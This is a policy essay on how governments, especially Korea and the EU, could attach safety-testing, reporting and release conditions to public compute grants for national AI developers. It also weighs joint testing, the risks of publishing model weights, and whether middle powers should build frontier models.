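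One advantage of keeping the tester close to the funder is that a ministry paying for a model can usually get access to it more easily than an independent agency can. An independent institute without access would achieve very little. It would be better to keep the access but let someone other than the ministry decide what to publish.

### The case for foreign and joint testing

A foreign institute has no stake in whether a Korean or Indian model succeeds, and it may have more experts. Britain's institute has more than six times as many staff as Japan's. If several governments trusted the same result, companies would also not have to repeat the test in each country. Kim gives this as a reason for aligning Korea's methods with other countries'.

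The Korean institute's record offers some support for the case for joint work. It published almost nothing for a year and a half, and its first detailed report was a joint one with Singapore. The timing doesn't prove that Singapore's involvement caused the change, but an institute can't easily shelve a report it shares with a foreign partner.

But foreign testers have their own interests. A Korean developer might hesitate as much as a Gulf one to give CAISI an unreleased model that competes with American products. Foreign testers may also miss problems that appear only in the local language. At the October seminar, 서 reports, Lee Han-ul of the company AIM Intelligence argued that Korea needs to be able to assess and control risky models independently while also working with other countries.

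Joint testing can address much of this if the model stays in its home country. A team from Singapore or Britain could bring its own tests to the isolated facility that Kim wants, run them alongside Korean staff and leave without a copy of the weights. The two institutes could agree in advance that each may publish its conclusions. They could leave out dangerous details, as the Canadian institute recommends in a paper for the network, and still explain what they tested and how.

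This would be easiest for general-purpose models, such as those in the Korean contest, and hardest for the offensive cyber model that Naver Cloud's consortium is building. A thorough test of the cyber model would show the visitors what Korea can attack and perhaps which weaknesses in Korea's own infrastructure the model has learned. Korea would probably have to test it alone or with a very close ally.

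## How safety conditions could be attached to public compute

Safety institutes mostly have to ask developers for access to unreleased models. A government that lends a developer thousands of processors can make that access a condition of the loan without passing a new law. It can also set conditions on testing, reporting, and how the developer releases the model. A funder can impose these allocation conditions at six points.

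| Point | Duty that fits | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Describe the starting model, the intended abilities and the release plan | Funding agency, with the safety institute for sensitive projects | Rejection |
| Contract | Give testers access, report incidents by a deadline, protect the weights | Funding agency | Repayment, loss of later support |
| Start of a large run | Declare dates, compute, data and expected abilities | Safety institute, using the compute provider's records | Provider withholds the full cluster |
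| Milestone review | Submit a saved copy of the model for testing | Safety institute or outside evaluator | Next batch of processors withheld |
| Release | Pass tests with the safeguards removed | Safety institute tests, a body outside the funding ministry decides | Delayed or restricted release |
| Operation | Report incidents, retest after major updates | Safety institute or regulator | Suspended hosting or public purchases |

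### What existing programs require

No public compute program is known to make tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of access. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes closest. Its requirements include full alignment with the AI Act, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, an announcement by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. The winner gets up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, was announced as the winner in June 2026.

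EUROPA would have to obey the AI Act anyway if it put its model on the EU market. The requirement mainly adds a second sanction, since the funder could presumably stop supplying processors. It may not lead to any testing, because the final model could fall below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If EuroHPC's machines together equal about 40,000 H100s, a guess based on JUPITER's 24,000, the award equals 1,000 H100s for a year. At 40 percent utilisation they would perform 1.3×10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Using a quarter of the award for experiments could bring the final model below it.

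Britain has published unusually detailed terms for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,300 processors. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI Project Description* lists research that helps reduce frontier risks among the project's purposes. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, the university must obtain any necessary ethics approval before the relevant work begins and report misconduct investigations within a month. But these duties apply to building and running the machine, and the terms expressly exclude users' own research projects. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the UK Sovereign AI Unit's call for researchers to use Isambard-AI, listed the selection criteria as fit with a priority area, ambition, and experience with large-scale computing.

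The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends that governments explore conditions on users' access to public compute, mainly to stop private companies from capturing most of the value. The contracts that set these conditions could also include safety terms.

### Screening applicants and writing the contract

Most applicants for public compute are building harmless things, so a funder needs a simple way to find the others. Innovate UK, Britain's innovation agency, already does this for projects that involve animals in *AI Champions*, its grant competition for frontier AI. These projects, if selected, must supply extra information on welfare and ethics, which the agency reviews before making the award. A compute funder could require and review similar information for projects that involve hacking or biology. It could also ask applicants which existing model they will start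 from, because adapting a very capable open-weight model takes little compute.

A project that raises concerns would then need a safety framework before receiving any processors. This should be a minimum requirement, not one score among several. For the Korean cybersecurity model, Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry planned to give 30 points for technical ability and experience, 30 for development goals and 40 for marketability and impact. Safety had no separate score, although one of the winning consortium's two models specialises in attacks.

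The contract should give the safety institute access to unreleased models, including versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, and set a deadline in days for reporting incidents. It should also cover every large model the developer trains during the funding period, whoever owns the chips. Otherwise, a company could avoid the conditions by using the state's chips only for experiments and training its main model on its own.

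Repayment is a weak sanction for a start-up, which can't return used processor time and may not have the cash to pay for it. The state could take shares instead, but this would increase the state's financial interest in an early release. Threatening to withhold future processor time usually gives the funder more influence, and contracts can make this easier by dividing the allocation into batches.

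### Notice before a large run

The Seoul commitments include assessing risks before and during training "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests what a developer could tell its government before training starts. His list includes the start and end dates, the expected compute, the cluster's location, and whether the training data include biological sequences. The developer would also estimate the model's capabilities, describe its security measures, and name the evaluators and the number of weeks they will have.

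Belfield argues that this is a small burden because a company planning a large run already has the information. Some of it is commercially sensitive, so he would limit the details to trusted bodies such as the home government. Early notice would particularly help small safety institutes, which could reserve staff for the week when training ends.

Officials can also check the figures against one another. If a developer declared 10,000 Rubins for 72 days, enough for about 10^26 operations, but expected to use only 3×10^25 operations, officials should ask what the rest of the time was for.

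An earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), goes further. It proposes that regulators eventually require a structured argument that a frontier training run is acceptably safe, as they do for nuclear power stations, and perhaps approve the run in advance. A Korean start-up training at 10^25 operations hardly needs this, but the ministry could reasonably ask for such an argument before it makes all 10,000 processors available to a project like Korea's planned frontier model.

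### Compute providers as checkpoints

The company that runs the data centre can see who is using its processors, how many they are using and for how long. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 proposal modelled on banks' customer checks, would require providers to verify the identity and owners of any customer buying more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. If the government made safety commitments compulsory, providers could also check that a customer was complying before granting access.

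*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that providers could share information, with privacy protections, to catch developers who split a training run into smaller pieces. The paper concludes that the US government would need new legal powers to require providers to halt a run that breaks safety rules. A funder of public compute can avoid much of this difficulty if its contracts with both the provider and the developer let it suspend access.

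The Korean government has few compute providers to deal with. It is buying 13,000 processors and placing them with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. But providers may also compete with the developers they serve. In the first year of the national contest, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud leased processors to the program while competing in it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. A provider shouldn't judge whether a rival's model, such as Upstage's, is safe or read the rival's training plans. It should only count processor-hours and suspend access when the funder tells it to.

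Providers also have limited insight into the models themselves. A usage record can show that a run reached 10^25 operations, but someone still has to test the model to determine whether it learned to find software vulnerabilities.

### A worked example with 10,000 processors

Suppose a government promises a developer 10,000 Rubin processors. It first supplies 2,000, which the developer uses for 90 days to train a pilot model. Testers examine the pilot before the government releases the other 8,000. The developer then trains its main model on all 10,000 for 72 days, and testers examine that model before anyone publishes the weights.

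At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the pilot takes 2.5×10^25 operations and the main model takes 10^26. The first test is assumed to take four weeks, about as long as the White House has discussed giving government testers. The second is assumed to take six weeks, which leaves time to fix a problem and retest.

| Step | Duration | Processors | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot training | 90 days | 2,000 | 4.3 million |
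| First test | 28 days | 100 | 67,000 |
| Main training | 72 days | 10,000 | 17.3 million |
| Test before publication | 42 days | 200 | 202,000 |

Testing would use about 269,000 processor-hours, or 1.2 percent of the processor time used for training. At the Korean ministry's price for B200 time, roughly 9,100 won an hour, testing would cost 2.4 billion won ($1.8 million). Rubin time would cost more, but testing would still use the same share of the total. Employing fifteen specialists at $200,000 a year for the ten weeks would add about $600,000.

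The assumed number of processors is generous. If testers made 10,000 attempts at tasks, each using 10 million tokens, a model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 10^22 operations. Even at 5 percent of peak speed, 200 Rubins would finish this work in three days. Testers could also repeat the larger adaptation in *Thomson* to see what fine-tuning might bring out, which would take about 17 days. Most of the six weeks would go to designing tests, reading results and fixing problems.

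If the other 8,000 processors sat idle during the first test, the program would lose 5.4 million processor-hours, twenty times what both tests use together. The funder could avoid this by scheduling the test while engineers install those processors, or by lending them to other users for a month. During the second test, the developer could start its next experiments immediately, so the test would delay only publication.

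If nothing overlapped, the program would fall ten weeks behind schedule. At fivefold growth a year, the leaders' training compute increases by about 36 percent in that time. That is a real setback for a developer trying to catch up, but programs already absorb similar delays for other reasons. The Korea Times (2025) reports that Korea's first contest review slipped from December to January because some teams couldn't get their processors working at full performance. The ministry called such problems a normal part of building large models.

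Tests during the main run need not interrupt it, because testers can use the copies of the model that developers save regularly. These tests matter in the example because the main model takes four times as much compute as the pilot. A pilot that barely passed would be poor evidence that the main model was safe, so the pilot's pass mark needs a margin.

The contract should also specify what happens if the model fails a safety test. For example, if the pilot model could take over a small company network, the government might release the second batch of compute only after the developer had improved its protection against theft of the model weights. If the main model could do this reliably, the developer might offer it as a monitored service and keep the weights private.

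### Why publishing the weights matters most

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can block requests, suspend users or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it cannot do this to other people's copies. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from a British defence think tank, notes that anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, so tests before publication should measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

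The contract needs a security standard that applies from the first day of training, because stolen weights have the same effect as published ones. If a developer agrees not to publish a dangerous model but protects it poorly, others can still get it, starting with whoever steals it.

Governments still have good reasons to want openness. Taxpayers who funded a model can use it without paying again, smaller companies can adapt it, and no foreign government can switch off copies already running at home. Outside researchers can also find faults that the developer missed. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) argues that an open model in all 24 official EU languages will bring the benefits of AI to more people and organisations. The Korean ministry gave high marks for open-source policies when it chose the first contest teams.

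The Grand Challenge requires EUROPA to comply with the AI Act and to publish its weights. These duties could conflict if evaluators found that the model made a serious cyberattack much easier and that its safeguards wouldn't survive fine-tuning. A funder should decide in advance that the safety duty takes priority, because once the model is finished, the funder will face strong pressure to keep its promise of openness.

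Winners of an earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A similar choice would let a developer with a dangerous model share its methods, a smaller version or its language data instead of the full model. Some methods may also be dangerous to publish, but the choice would keep much of the public benefit. The government could also provide the full model to hospitals and universities through a public service.

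### Objections

#### Programs that are already behind can't afford delays

In the example, testing takes little compute and some of the delay is avoidable. Staffing is a bigger problem, because a start-up may have nobody who can test for biological risks, and hiring an expert could take longer than the test. The government should pay for the testers, not just require a report. Korea's 2027 safety allocation is less than 30 billion won, but the processor time in the example would cost only 2.4 billion won, about a twelfth of that upper bound.

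Projects far below the frontier should face much lighter duties. For a small translation model, the answers on the application form should usually be enough.

#### Developers can use private compute instead

Some developers, such as Mistral and Naver Cloud, rely mainly on their own processors, so their governments should also put the safety terms attached to public compute into purchases, investments and data agreements.

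A company with little money of its own would find it harder to leave public compute, because it would be giving up a subsidy worth tens of millions of dollars to avoid a few weeks of testing. Customer checks at private providers would further reduce the incentive to leave if they applied to every large training run in the country. Without such checks, a developer could still rent processors abroad.

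#### Governments won't punish national champions

Korea has already eliminated Naver Cloud, NC AI and Motif from its contest, but not for safety reasons. When it looked for a replacement team, it reserved the right to choose nobody, according to The Asia Business Daily. These decisions were easier because the ministry still had other teams. The frontier project will probably have one main developer, so stopping its processors could stop the whole program.

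Anton Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a state that has put a few hundred million into a national developer will be tempted to wait another year or two before admitting failure, because the admission would be politically damaging. The same incentive could lead a minister to ignore a bad test result.

Smaller sanctions would help, since a minister is more likely to delay one batch of processors by a month than to cancel a project. The contract could also make the delay automatic if the developer fails a test or refuses access. Someone outside the funding ministry should make the release decision. A determined government could still change the contract, but it would have to do so openly.

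Larger rewards at each stage would give the funder more leverage. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a 24-month, €125 million competition to create up to three frontier labs, with as much as €1 billion in later funding, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026). If the later funding depended on a safety review, each lab would have a strong reason to pass it.

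#### Models behind the frontier add little risk

This is often true, and a short test can establish it. Evaluators could compare the new model with the best available open-weight model on dangerous tasks such as hacking. If the new model did clearly worse on all of them, the developer could publish it within days.

The comparison needs an upper limit, so that standards don't slip with each release, and it needs to cover specialised abilities. Anyone who uses this objection to avoid all testing is assuming what the tests would show.

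### Whether middle powers should build frontier models at all

Attaching conditions to public compute presupposes that spending on national developers makes sense, which Leicht doubts. He thinks no middle power can match the leaders' capital, chips and talent, and that an economy forced to use its national champion's weaker models will lose to competitors using better ones. He would rather have governments negotiate long-term access to American models through several suppliers and keep some computing capacity at home. A shared European fallback such as Mistral could be worth maintaining for the worst case.

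Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* applies a similar argument to safety policy. He believes that middle powers' attempts to control how American and Chinese companies develop AI don't work and provoke a backlash. He thinks these countries should prepare for AI's effects at home by defending against AI-enabled attacks and protecting people whose work loses its value. He also criticises safety advocates for opposing European model development out of concern that it might add another competitor to the race.

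His warning about American retaliation applies much less to allocation conditions, because a government that requires a safety test for access to its own processors isn't telling an American company what to do. The conditions may also suit his approach, since the testers would learn how to protect domestic power grids and hospitals. His criticism of subfrontier champions is harder to answer, because safety terms can make a national model less dangerous without making it worth the money.

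Leicht acknowledged a few days later that the June directive also weakened the case for relying on imports. He estimated that a serious alternative would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $65 billion for staff and $80 billion to maintain public support. He proposed a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia because he doubted that Britain, Japan or Korea would reliably resist American pressure. He considered a cheaper version pointless and didn't expect governments to attempt the full one.

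#### The case for pooling

Supporters of pooling argue that countries could share the large fixed cost of training a model, then run it separately under their own laws. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training with writing a book and running the model with printing copies. The post cites CERN and Airbus as precedents, and counts 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who left those countries for American laboratories.

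Brookings proposes that countries share major training runs, computing infrastructure and testing while each keeps control of its own applications. The shared effort would concentrate on industrial AI and critical services, where buyers care who controls the system. Even this narrower effort would need several hundred billion dollars, and existing European and national instruments could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Chatham House also sees value in joint models and compute, but expects the EU to gain bargaining power rather than become a frontier leader.

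In some early steps, the EU launched a European Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 and scheduled the first meeting of an expert forum for April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026). SPRIND has told its applicants to look for a new kind of AI instead of trying to catch up with OpenAI. Leicht replies that the leading labs can use their greater compute to search for new methods too.

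Pooling compute would replace several national training runs with one that all the members could inspect for safety. They could pay in instalments and require a joint test before each payment, and no single ministry would own the project. The members would first have to agree how many votes it takes to stop a run. Otherwise, one government might protect a dangerous model because its own companies wanted it. Belfield's version of pooling includes the United States in an allied project with strict security. That would make chips easier to obtain but leave the other members dependent on Washington.

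#### Whether more developers help international agreement

International agreement is easier when few organisations can build the most capable systems. Belfield's proposals depend on regulators being able to concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Each state-backed frontier developer would add another party to negotiate with and another set of data centres to inspect. A government might also refuse limits when its own expensive project was about to catch up. If that project published its model weights, the organisations relevant to an agreement could far outnumber the signatories.

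The opposing argument is that countries without important capabilities have little influence over any agreement. Leicht, despite his scepticism, thinks stronger middle powers might one day become a third centre of influence on advanced AI. He also warns that weak and frightened ones could destabilise the situation, for example by using their place in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development.

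A country can get a seat in negotiations without a frontier model. The Netherlands has influence because ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and Japan and Korea have it because they supply materials and memory. A model well behind the leaders, such as Korea's best in August, probably adds little to that influence. But a developer well short of the frontier could still complicate an agreement by publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

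Conditions on access to public compute could make a middle power a more useful party to an agreement. Belfield proposes that only states with a certified system of frontier regulation should be allowed to import advanced chips. A government that already recorded its largest training runs and let foreign experts join its tests would have much of the evidence that such a system needs. It could also ask the United States to do the same for American models running in its data centres, though the United States would have little reason to agree unless the government had something to offer in return.
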